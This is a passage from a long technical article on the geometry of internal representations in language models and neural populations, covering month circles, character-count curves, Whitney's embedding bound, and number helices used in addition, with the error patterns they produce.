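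Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked this in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using 17 million words of Wikipedia text. The first four components of the month vectors were the *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 modes. Successive months were typically 31 degrees apart in the *k* = 1 plane and 66 in the *k* = 2 plane, close to the predicted 30 and 60. Karkada and colleagues found a similar loop in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

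### One mode is enough to embed the months

The *k* = 1 mode is a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 2π*j*/12. It is one-to-one, and its derivative is never zero. Adding coordinates can't merge two separate points or make a non-zero derivative vanish, so the whole curve is an embedding whenever λ₁ is positive, regardless of the other modes.

The *k* = 2 mode goes round its circle twice a year, so on its own it gives January and July the same point. Together, *k* = 2 and *k* = 3 would separate all the months even without the first mode, because *k* = 2 gives the same point only to months six months apart, and *k* = 3 only to months four or eight months apart.

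Plots of these curves can still show crossings. Plotting cos θ from the first mode against sin 2θ from the second gives the figure eight from earlier, although the full curve has no crossing. Karkada and colleagues show that any two components trace a Lissajous curve, the pattern that two sine waves at right angles draw, and many of these curves cross themselves.

Karkada and colleagues found that association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If the decline is exactly exponential, the formula for λₖ implies that the first mode, a circle, accounts for at most 63% of the variance, and the first two modes together for at most 79%. At the common 80% threshold, a researcher would report that the loop spans at least five dimensions, although two are enough to embed it.

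Years don't wrap round, so their modes are still sines and cosines, but the frequencies don't fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The first component rises through most of the range but folds, turning back before each end. Suppose the association between two years from 1700 to 2020 fell by a factor of *e* for every 80 years between them. By Karkada and colleagues' formula, the folds would then be about 50 years from each end. With the second component added, the years form an open loop that doesn't cross itself, whatever the rate of decline.

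### How far the explanation reaches

Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months appear together and still recovered the circle. Many other words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", are seasonal, and their associations with the months are enough to put the months in order.

The derivation applies to fixed word vectors, however, and transformers add other effects. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that its activations are similar for years with the same last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found some sparse autoencoder features that respond to the last digit and so become active every ten years. Both effects bring distant years closer together than the interval between them would suggest.

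For the sky, Storan and colleagues replaced the waves on a circle with spherical harmonics, their counterparts on a sphere. There are 2ℓ + 1 harmonics of degree ℓ. The degree 1 harmonics are the coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* of a point on the sphere, and the degree 2 harmonics include products such as *xy*. At layer 72 of Mistral Large 2, degree 1 dominated the first four components, degree 2 dominated the next four, and degree 3 appeared after that. Five of the seven models showed the same order. Degree 1 takes up four components instead of three because the difference between stars and constellations accounts for much of the first.

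The representation is topologically a sphere. Storan and colleagues conclude that it "is not a sphere" but a set of spherical harmonics, which is true only of its exact geometry. The degree 1 coordinates alone embed the sphere, so adding higher degrees bends it into more dimensions without creating a crossing. Degree 2 alone would merge every point of the sky with the point directly opposite, turning the sphere into a projective plane. In Mistral Large 2, the degree 1 part is the clearest, with an average cosine similarity to the true positions of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects.

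### Reported dimensions

The table compares the generic bound with the number of dimensions in each study.

| Variable | Model and layer | Study | *n* | 2*n* + 1 | Dimensions reported | Status of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue; dates of the year | OpenAI text vectors | Modell and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 3 | Chosen for plots |
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Modell and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 3 | Chosen for plots |
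| Release dates | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Modell | 1 | 3 | 5 | Chosen for interpretation; 3 for steering |
| US places | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Modell | 2 | 5 | 32 | Chosen for interpretation |
| Weekdays, months, letters, ages | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 | Wurgaft and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 64 | Chosen before fitting |
| Months | Word vectors | Storan and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 4 | Components that match the predicted modes |
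| Mean and standard deviation | Llama 3.2 1B, layer 14 | Sarfati and colleagues | 2 | 5 | None | Plots of leading components only |
| Stars and constellations | Seven models, all layers | Berdnikov and Liokumovich | 2 | 5 | 4 or 8 | Chosen for the regression |
| Stars and constellations | Mistral Large 2, layer 72 | Storan and colleagues | 2 | 5 | 16 | Chosen; degrees 1 to 3 would fill 15 |

Most of these numbers describe the analysis, not the model. We can't infer a curve's span from the three dimensions of a plot or the 64 that Wurgaft and colleagues kept. The evidence is better for the months and the sky, because the researchers compared individual components with a prediction. They found the predicted structure in four components for the months and at least eight for the sky, more than the generic bounds of three and five. The six components that hold 95% of the character-count curve's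 variance also exceed the bound of three.

### Many variables at once

A language model has to represent many variables in the same vector, so the joint state matters as well as each curve. If *k* variables with intrinsic dimensions *n*₁ to *n*ₖ can all vary independently, their joint state has intrinsic dimension *N* = *n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ. By Whitney's theorem, a generic map of this joint state has no crossings if the ambient dimension is at least 2*N* + 1. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions satisfies this for *N* up to 2,047, which is enough for 2,047 curves or 1,023 surfaces. Normalising the vector to a fixed length raises the requirement to 2*N* + 2, which 4,096 dimensions still meet exactly at *N* = 2,047.

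No published study makes this count for language models. The count also needs one check, because under superposition the joint map is a sum, φ₁(*z*₁) + … + φₖ(*z*ₖ), and a property of almost all maps could fail for every sum. The earlier perturbation argument still works for sums. Suppose we choose an embedding *g*ᵢ of each variable and add a small term *A*ᵢ*g*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) to its curve or surface, where *A*ᵢ is a random matrix. The list (*g*₁(*z*₁), …, *g*ₖ(*z*ₖ)) is an embedding of the joint state, and the added terms together equal one random matrix applied to this list. Almost every such perturbation therefore removes all crossings, and the perturbed map is still a sum.

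The limit drops from 2,047 curves to 1,023 if each variable can also be present to a greater or lesser degree. Modell and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each variable's contribution by a strength that can be zero. Each curve then sweeps out a surface as the strength changes, so each variable uses two dimensions of the joint state instead of one.

Sparsity leaves more room to avoid crossings. Bhalla and colleagues assume that only a few of a model's many variables are present in any one vector. A prompt about cooking, for example, may involve temperatures and times but no stars. Two states that involve different sets of variables, with total dimensions *N* and *N*′, generically never coincide if *N* + *N*′ is less than the ambient dimension. There are only finitely many pairs of sets, so almost every perturbation separates all of them at once. The limit of 2,047 therefore applies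 to the variables present together, not to all the variables the model can represent. In principle, a model could have curves for a million variables in 4,096 dimensions, as long as no vector contains more than 2,047 of them.

Linear readouts need much more room, because reading one curve without interference requires a subspace that the other curves do not enter. If each curve spans six dimensions, only 682 curves fit into 4,096 dimensions this way. Beyond that number, the dimensions of the spans add up to more than the ambient dimension, which is how Bhalla and colleagues define superposition. With between 683 and 2,047 such curves present, the vector generically still determines every value, but linear readouts can no longer isolate all the curves exactly. Sparsity helps here too, because an absent variable causes no interference.

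The guarantee against near-crossings also weakens as variables are added. The earlier bound on the probability that two well-separated states land within a distance δ of each other is proportional to δ^(*m* − 2*N*). With ten curves in 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is 4,076, so halving δ divides the bound by 2^4,076. With 2,047 curves, the exponent is 2, so halving δ divides the bound by only four. The limit on the number of curves is far lower for a component that reads a projection of the stream. For example, an attention head that reads 64 dimensions generically has room for only 31 curves at once.

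## Why do models use more dimensions than are needed to avoid crossings?

An interval embeds in one dimension, and almost any smooth map of it into three dimensions has no crossings. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line on a curve that spans about six dimensions. Researchers have suggested that the extra dimensions separate neighbouring values without requiring long vectors, let later components read more functions of the value, and help the model compare two quantities. Some of the extra dimensions may also be a by-product of the training data.

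### The character-count curve

Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that requires fairly precise counting. In text wrapped at 50 characters, the model should predict a line break whenever the next word would run past the limit. One of their prompts stops at 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would take up ten more, including its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break.

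The mean vectors from layer 2 for the 150 counts form something like a helix in the first three of their six leading components and a more complicated twist in the other three.

A sparse dictionary of 10 million features, trained on the model's activations, contains ten that track the count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts, two of the features are active. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the direction of each feature.

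Two experiments show that the model uses the subspace that holds the curve. In the first, the researchers deleted the curve's leading components from one early layer, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the second, which used the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the mean vector for the true count and added the mean vector for a different count. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line, though the experiment doesn't show that all six dimensions are necessary.

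### Resolution without long vectors

The simplest way to represent a count *c* is as a point on a ray, at distance *c*δ from the origin. Neighbouring counts are then δ apart, and δ must be large enough for a readout to separate them despite the scatter. But the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and such a range of lengths causes problems in a transformer.

Normalisation makes this worse, because it merges all the points on the ray. A straight line that misses the origin avoids this merging, but after normalisation it covers less than half a circle. The 150 counts would have to fit within less than 180 degrees, which leaves about 1.2 degrees per step.

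A curved path can be longer without leaving the same ball. Suppose no vector may be longer than *R*. A straight segment through the centre has length 2*R*, so 150 evenly spaced counts are 0.013*R* apart. On a circle of radius *R*, they are 0.042*R* apart. Now use six dimensions and combine three waves:

φ(θ) = (*R*/√3) (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)

Every point still has length *R*, but the speed is *R*√((1 + 4 + 9)/3), or 2.16 times that of the circle. Neighbouring counts are now about 0.09*R* apart, nearly seven times as far as on the segment. (On a closed curve the counts 1 and 150 are also neighbours, so a real model would have to leave a gap.)

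A path in three dimensions can be as long as one in more dimensions if it winds around a sphere like thread on a ball, but its strands then lie close together. Extra dimensions leave more room between them.

A longer curve helps only against scatter from the rest of the input. If the model has miscounted, the activation is at the wrong place on the curve, and stretching the curve doesn't correct it. Miscounting may account for much of the error of about five characters in Gurnee and colleagues' logistic probes. Their single linear probe, with an R² of 0.985, would also have an error of about five if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. So the 150 logistic probes seem to have been little better than one direction for estimating the count.

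### Ripples from a target similarity

Gurnee and colleagues also built a toy model of the curve's shape. It starts with 150 unit vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and at right angles to all the others. An exact realisation of this pattern can use up to 150 dimensions. They found the best five-dimensional approximation by keeping only the five leading eigenvectors of the matrix of desired similarities.

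As with the months, the similarity depends only on the interval between two points, so the eigenvectors are waves. The leading five are a constant and the sine and cosine of the first two frequencies. If each vector is similar only to very close neighbours, the five eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the similarity of two points an angle θ apart becomes

*s*(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

This equals 1 at θ = 0 and falls to zero at 72 degrees. It reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, returns to zero at 144 degrees and rises to 0.2 for opposite points. The target similarity was zero for all these distant pairs. Engineers call this oscillation ringing, and it also appears around sharp edges in an image that has lost its high frequencies.

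The mean vectors for character counts show the same pattern, with positive similarity between neighbours, negative further away, then positive again. The ringing also grows stronger over the first few layers while the peak narrows, as the toy model predicts. Waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in the real curve than the same number of principal components. They are not the best description because the curve's features widen at higher counts. The toy model shows that ripples follow from a particular target similarity, but it doesn't show that training optimizes for that target.

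### A simulation that gets stuck in three dimensions

In a second model, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on the unit sphere in six dimensions, with a fixed circular order. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in this order and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled closed curve, and their similarities show two rings.

With only three dimensions, a good run of the simulation produces a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles Modell and colleagues' plots of hues and dates. Some runs get stuck in a poor arrangement, though. The researchers explain that a generic curve on the surface of a sphere crosses itself, and small movements of the points can't remove such a crossing.

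Running the simulation in four dimensions and then selecting three solves the problem. This matches the earlier count for normalised activations, which gave four coordinates for a curve. Another solution is to widen the zone of attraction until the points form a plain circle, then narrow it again.

Extra dimensions can therefore help a system reach an arrangement that would also fit in fewer dimensions. The V-shaped curve in Zhan and colleagues' autoencoders had a similar difficulty, because its arms couldn't swing apart in a one-number code. Spare dimensions might help language models in the same way during training, but neither example tests this.

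### More functions for a linear readout

Attention heads and MLP neurons start by taking linear projections of the activation. Modell and colleagues suggest that models arrange their representations so that such projections can compute as many useful functions as possible.

They give an example in which *z* runs from 0 to 1 and every activation has length 1. To make *z* itself readable, an arc is enough:

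φ(*z*) = (√(1 − *c*²*z*²), *cz*)

where *c* is a positive constant no larger than 1. The second coordinate gives *z* up to a factor, and the first only keeps the length at 1. To make every polynomial up to degree *p* readable, use the coordinates *c*, *cz*, *cz*², …, *cz*^*p*, with *c* small enough, and add one more to fix the length. This takes *p* + 2 coordinates, so cubic polynomials take five. A readout that can add its own constant doesn't need the first of these, which leaves *p* + 1.

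The same reasoning applies to any curve or surface. If its span dimension is *s*, the functions *w*·φ(*z*) + *b* that a linear readout with a constant can compute form a space of dimension *s* + 1. This is because the smallest flat subspace that contains the curve or surface has *s* coordinates, and these are linearly independent of each other and of the constant function 1. A linear relation between them would confine the curve or surface to a smaller flat subspace. A curve that spans six dimensions therefore allows seven independent functions, and a straight line allows only two, the constant and one other.

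In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) use linear field probing, which assigns a point in activation space to each value of a variable, whereas an ordinary linear probe finds one point for the whole variable. They prove in general that the geometry of these points fully determines which functions are linearly readable. Sarfati and colleagues applied the method to the surface that represents mean and standard deviation in Llama 3.2. Probes for neighbouring means were similar, but the surface curved, so no single direction worked well over the whole range.

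Detecting a middle range shows what a straight line can't do. A linear readout with a threshold can divide the values on a line only into those above some point and those below it. On the parabola (*z*, *z*²), a linear readout can compute

(*z* − *a*)(*b* − *z*) = −*ab* + (*a* + *b*)*z* − *z*²

which is positive only between *a* and *b*. Two dimensions are therefore enough in principle to detect any single range, as each of the ten character-count features does. But for the range from 0.45 to 0.55, this readout peaks at only 0.0025 and falls to about −0.25 at the ends of the interval, so even slight scatter can hide the peak. Extra dimensions allow sharper peaks. This may explain why a model would use six dimensions when two are enough in principle.

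A network could also keep a straight representation and compute these functions with MLP neurons, which are nonlinear. So the argument from linear readout shows that extra dimensions are useful, but not that a model must have them.

### Comparing two quantities

To decide whether a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count *i* with the line width *k*. An attention head does this by multiplying the vector for each quantity by a matrix and taking the dot product of the results. If each quantity is represented in a single dimension, the dot product has the form (*αi* + *β*)(*γk* + *δ*). For a given width, this is a linear function of *i*, so it can't peak when the count is just below the width.

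On a circle it can. Represent *i* and *k* by the angles θᵢ and θₖ, and rotate the first point by an angle α before taking the dot product. The result is

cos(θᵢ + α − θₖ)

which is largest when the second angle is ahead of the first by exactly α. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that use such a rotation to detect the end of a line. Two dimensions are enough for a peak, and higher frequencies make it narrower.

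The rotation has to move every point along the curve by the same amount. If the curve is built from waves, one linear map can do this by rotating the plane of the first frequency by α, the plane of the second by 2α, and so on. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a generic curve of high curvature, such as those in their simulation, doesn't allow any such map. The need for resolution could therefore explain why the curve is long, but not why a linear map can slide it along itself.

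Other comparisons use much less of the curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, which of two two-digit numbers was larger. The model represents numbers along a curve but compares them along straight directions. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two numbers occupy different directions in a plane. MLP neurons then compare them over limited ranges and combine the results.

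The researchers tested this by swapping activations between prompts. Swapping only the coordinates in this plane, which spans two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, affected the answer about as much as swapping the whole stream at layer 14. The curved part must therefore serve another purpose or no purpose at all.

### Separate jobs for separate dimensions

The extra dimensions may let a model identify a number after comparing it with others. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small model with one attention layer to report the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. They prove that if neighbouring numbers must differ by a fixed margin in the comparison, the shortest vectors that meet this condition lie on a ray.

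The model can compare numbers represented along the ray, but it needs at least one more dimension to name them. Its final readout scores each candidate answer by taking the dot product of the vector with that candidate's weights, then chooses the candidate with the highest score. Moving along the ray multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the model always chooses the same candidate.

In the trained model, the first principal component accounts for 70% of the variance and orders the numbers, while the rest of the representation is curved. Replacing the first component with that of a larger number changed which token the model selected as the largest in 40% of the relevant cases, but changed the number it reported in under 1%. Replacing the rest in the same way changed the reported number in 92% and the selection in under 3%.

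Yet naming the numbers doesn't require a curve. A straight line that misses the origin is enough. Represent the number *i* by (1, *i*), and give candidate *j* the weights (−*j*²/2, *j*). Its score is then

*ij* − *j*²/2 = *i*²/2 − (*i* − *j*)²/2

which is highest when *j* = *i*. Hindupur and colleagues also found a similar curve when they gave each candidate an added constant, which lets the readout name numbers on a ray. The need to name the numbers therefore explains the second dimension but not the curvature.

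### Dimensions inherited from the data

Some extra dimensions may exist even if no later computation needs them. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the ripples are the higher frequencies in word co-occurrence statistics. Word2vec also learns these ripples, although it has no later layers to use them for a readout or a rotation.

The higher frequencies still help a linear probe. Karkada and colleagues predicted the year from the leading components of word vectors and found that each added frequency made the prediction more precise, as long as the probe had fewer components than training examples. A simple case shows why. For *z* between −1 and 1, the half-wave sin(π*z*/2) predicts *z* with an R² of 0.986. The fit isn't perfect because the half-wave flattens towards the ends. Adding a small multiple of sin(3π*z*/2) corrects most of this and raises the R² to 0.998. A dimension can therefore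 improve a probe's predictions without this showing that training created the dimension for that purpose.

Word statistics are a less convincing explanation for character counts, which the model has to compute from token lengths. Gurnee and colleagues found that the important attention heads in layer 0 each write almost along a straight line, and only the sum of their outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. A straight representation would seem to need fewer heads, so the curved one probably improves the model's predictions enough for training to favour it.

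### Narrow tuning curves in the brain

Populations of neurons can also use far more dimensions than an embedding needs. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated the number for neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves. Suppose the variable runs round a circle of length 1, the centres of the tuning curves are evenly spaced, and each curve has width σ. The covariance between two neurons depends only on the distance between their centres, so the principal components are again waves. The variance of the component with frequency *p* is proportional to

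exp(−4π²σ²*p*²)

Narrow tuning curves contain high frequencies, so the variance falls off slowly from one frequency to the next. About 0.44/σ components hold 95% of the variance, where σ is the width of each tuning curve as a fraction of the circle. If the width is 1% of the circle, that is about 44 dimensions, although two are enough to embed a circle.

The result doesn't depend on the exact bell shape. If a neuron's activity overlaps with that of only *K* of the *N* neurons, including itself, at least *N*/*K* of the components have non-zero variance. This is a version of the uncertainty principle, by which a function and its frequency spectrum can't both be narrow.

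The number of dimensions needed to hold most of the variance grows exponentially with the number of variables. A population with fairly broad tuning to eight variables needs more than 600,000 dimensions to hold 95% of the variance. By Whitney's theorem, 17 dimensions are enough for a generic map of eight variables to have no crossings.

The growth is so fast because each neuron responds to a combination of values, and its tuning curve is a product of one function for each variable. Under superposition, the variables' contributions add instead. If two variables each span six dimensions on their own, their sum spans at most 12. Each variable has seven linearly readable functions, counting the constant, and the products of these functions can span 7 × 7 − 1 = 48 dimensions. A linear readout of the larger representation can respond to particular combinations of the two values, whereas a readout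 of the sum can only add a function of one to a function of the other.

De and Chaudhuri derived these numbers from idealised tuning curves without noise. In recordings, a researcher can find at most as many dimensions as there are recorded neurons.

### From three dimensions to seven in monkey V2

In *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found products of this kind in V2, an area of the visual cortex. They analysed recordings of 93 neurons in two macaques that had learned to judge the tilt of an illusory edge between moving dots. The eight stimuli combined three features of the motion, each with two settings. If we write the settings as *x*, *y* and *z*, each equal to 1 or −1, the stimuli are the corners of a cube, and the product *xyz* determines whether the edge tilts left or right.

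No plane through the cube separates the left-tilted stimuli from the right-tilted ones, because neighbouring corners always have opposite tilts. The neurons' responses contained a slightly distorted copy of this cube in three dimensions. The responses also varied along four other directions, corresponding to the products *xy*, *yz*, *zx* and *xyz*. On average, information about the three features appeared 51 milliseconds after the stimulus, information about the products of two features after 65 milliseconds, and information about the tilt after 87 milliseconds.

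There are 256 ways to divide eight stimuli into two labelled groups. A plane can make only 104 of these divisions in the original cube, but a linear readout of the seven-dimensional representation can make all of them. The readout can combine eight independent functions, the seven dimensions and a constant, which is enough to assign any values to the eight stimuli.

Ma and colleagues ask why the representation has seven dimensions when the task needs only four, the three features and the tilt. They suggest that the extra dimensions make the judgement more robust or prepare the area for other tasks. A simpler possible explanation is that eight points can span at most seven dimensions, and a varied enough set of nonlinear neurons will usually reach that maximum, whether or not the animal needs them all. In Ma and colleagues' own simulation, neurons that mixed the three features with sufficiently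 varied random weights and passed the result through a ReLU also produced seven dimensions.

### Whitney's number as a floor

Whitney's 2*n* + 1 is the minimum number of dimensions that ensures a generic map keeps different values of a variable apart, where *n* is the variable's intrinsic dimension. It depends only on *n*, not on the scatter, the range of values or what later components compute, so it doesn't predict how many dimensions a model will use.

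In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of characters so far and the number remaining both have intrinsic dimension 1, so Whitney's number is three for each. The first count runs to 150, and six components hold 95% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues measured the second only below 40, and two components hold 92% of its variance. They attribute the lower number of components to the smaller range, over which the model can separate neighbouring counts with less curvature.

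## Do parts of a language model send different values to the same place?

Parts of a language model do send different values to the same place, often without harm. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an attention head that helps to detect the end of a line gives almost the same output when 5 characters remain as when 17 do. The residual stream still separates the two cases because other heads add different outputs to it. Distant values also merge in parts of language models' representations of numbers, and in small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face. Sometimes another part of the network has to compensate for the merging, and sometimes the task itself requires different values to give the same result.

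### A head that folds the distance to the end of the line

The heads that detect the end of a line, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, use the rotation described earlier to compare the number of characters so far, *i*, with the line width, *k*. The current token's vector represents *i*, and an earlier newline token's vector represents *k*. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but inside one boundary head, the similarity between a count and a slightly larger width is almost 1.

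The head therefore gives the newline the most weight when the number of characters remaining, *r* = *k* − *i*, has a particular value. A head's weights on all the tokens add up to 1, and its output is the weighted average of one vector from each token. Write *A*(*r*) for the weight on the newline, *v* for the vector from the newline and *u* for the average vector from the other tokens. The output is

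*A*(*r*)*v* + (1 − *A*(*r*))*u* = *u* + *A*(*r*)(*v* − *u*)

If *u* and *v* stay roughly constant, the output moves along a straight line as *r* changes. The weight *A*(*r*) rises to a peak and then falls, so the output moves out along the line and then back. This is a fold, in which pairs of distances on opposite sides of the peak share an output.

Gurnee and colleagues' measurements fit this simple picture. The output of each boundary head is almost one-dimensional. The output of head 0, which confuses 5 with 17, changes a lot between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, but less in between, where the turning point should be. A head with its peak at *r* = 0 would have no fold, but its weight would probably level off further from the end of the line, making larger distances hard to tell apart.

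### How the other heads remove the fold

Two more boundary heads in the same layer rotate the curves by different amounts, so their outputs turn back at different distances. Head 1's output varies most when 10 to 20 characters remain, and head 2's when 5 to 15 remain.

Suppose one head's weight depends only on how far *r* is from 11, and another's only on how far *r* is from 15. The first head merges 5 with 17, because both are 6 away from its peak at 11. The second head gives them different outputs, because 5 is 10 away from 15 and 17 is 2 away. In general, the first head merges *r* with 22 − *r* and the second merges *r* with 30 − *r*, so no two different values are merged by both heads.

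The residual stream receives only the sum of the two heads' outputs. If the heads write along different lines, this sum determines both weights and therefore separates all the values. If they wrote along the same line, the outputs would add up to a single number, which could again be the same for different values.

In Haiku, the sum of the three heads traces a curve in two dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the curve spaces the values evenly. A generic curve can cross itself in two dimensions but not in three, so this result depends on the particular directions the heads have learned. They also showed that the plane affects the model's predictions, by repeating the two experiments they had run on the character-count curve.

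The fold in head 0 would cause errors only if a later component read that head's output direction alone. Haiku also has groups of about three boundary heads in other layers, with similar offsets.

### Numbers on several circles at once

Representations of whole numbers combine several maps that each merge distant values. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models that each treat such a number as a single token. They modelled the activation for the number *a* as

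φ(*a*) = *a* **l** + Σ_T [cos(2π*a*/*T*) **c**_T + sin(2π*a*/*T*) **s**_T], for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where **l**, **c**_T and **s**_T are fixed vectors. With a single period *T*, this would be an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With four, each period adds its own circle. In GPT-J the fixed vectors are mostly at right angles to each other, so a later component could read one circle and ignore the rest.

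Adding *T* to *a* adds a full turn to the angle 2π*a*/*T*, which changes neither the cosine nor the sine. The circle with period *T* therefore maps *a* and *a* + *T* to the same point. The table shows this for the number 7, with a radius of 1 for every circle.

| Part of the representation | Numbers from 0 to 99 at the same point as 7 | Distance from 7 to 8 | Distance from 7 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
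| Period 2 | All 50 odd numbers | 2 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 2, 7, 12, …, 97 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 7, 17, 27, …, 97 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Period 100 | Only 7 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Linear term | Only 7 | 1 step | 10 steps |

Combining periods 2, 5 and 10 doesn't separate 7 from 17, because they differ by 10, which is a multiple of all three periods. Adding periods 2 and 5 to period 10 separates no additional numbers, although it does move neighbouring numbers further apart. If *a* could take any value between 0 and 100, the combined map would be an immersion that traces the same closed loop ten times, sending ten values to each point.

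Either the circle with period 100 or the linear term is enough to separate 7 from 17. But 7 and 8 are only a tenth as far apart on the period-100 circle as on the period-10 circle. The period-10 circle is therefore useful for separating neighbouring numbers, and the period-100 circle for separating numbers that end in the same digit, much as the units and tens digits are in decimal notation.

In principle, a line alone could separate all the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J by fitting a line to the activations and adding numbers along it. The line fitted very well (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A representation with a short period separates neighbours far better than the line does, but it merges distant numbers.

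The period-100 circle repeats after 99, so it sends 7 and 107 to the same point. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, since the leading principal component of its activations jumps at 100.

### Which parts does the model use for addition?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by replacing activations. They gave the model a problem such as 3 + 12, replaced the activation for 3 with the formula's prediction for another number, say 7, and measured how much the score for 19 rose. In GPT-J, at the best layer for each method, the average increases were:

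- 8.34 with the model's actual activation for the new number
- 7.21 with the helix, meaning all four circles and the linear term
- 6.83 with the four circles alone
- 6.13 with the leading nine principal components
- 3.09 with a polynomial of degree nine

The helix keeps 86% of the full effect, and removing the linear term reduces the effect only slightly. The circle with period 100 can therefore provide most of the separation between numbers such as 7 and 17. In Pythia, the best helix with one period used 100, and the best with two used 10 and 100, the periods that correspond to decimal digits. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

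The helix formula doesn't capture everything. In GPT-J, principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, where they raised the score by 6.65, compared with 5.16 for the helix. Whatever the components contain beyond the helix could also help to separate numbers.

### Errors that are close in digits

A model that lost the long periods and kept the short ones should get the units digit right and the tens digit wrong. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. When they removed the waves with periods longer than about 10 from the output of every MLP layer, accuracy fell to 36%, and the wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the units digit correct. When they instead removed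 the shorter periods from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78% and the errors were smaller than 6.

A network of the same design trained from scratch on addition had no strong short-period waves. It reached 94% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

Unmodified models make similar mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that 73% of Phi-2's addition errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's, 93% of GPT-J's, and 100% of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to add between four and eight numbers. About 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which often wasn't the units digit.

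But a missed carry also produces an error of exactly 10, without any merging. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation in GPT-J. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when adding the units digits required a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest instead that the errors come from how the model turns its representation of the sum into scores for the possible answers. Those scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly.

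Carrying explains more of the errors in later models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Depending on the model, 63% to 92% of the mistakes came from misaligning the two numbers or from mishandling a carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. A carry error changes one digit by one, so the wrong answer has nearly the same digits as the right one even if the model represents every digit distinctly.

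In a second test, which involved no carrying, Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. The model was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. A model that compared positions along a line should do best on pairs that differ in the hundreds, because those numbers are furthest apart.

They also trained a probe for each digit to map the model's activation to a point on a circle with ten positions. Together, the probes recovered every digit correctly for about 91% of numbers, whereas a single circle for the whole number recovered fewer than 1%. Reversing the activation along a probe's two directions should move the point halfway around the circle, which adds 5 to that digit modulo 10 and changes 375 to 325, for example. This gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and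 came close in about half.

These digit circles differ from Kantamneni and Tegmark's. On a circle for the tens digit, 30 and 39 share a point, and the representation jumps between 39 and 40. On their circle with period 100, the representation moves gradually from 30 to 40. Only the gradual version is a continuous curve, but a real model may contain a mixture of the two.

More recent, indirect evidence comes from multiplication errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random wrong digit. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at about 68–70%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Qwen3.5-2B therefore seems to retain whether a digit is odd or even after losing its exact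 value, as it would if it kept the digit's position on a circle with period 2 but lost its position on the others. However, Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the activations.

### Averaging two points on a circle

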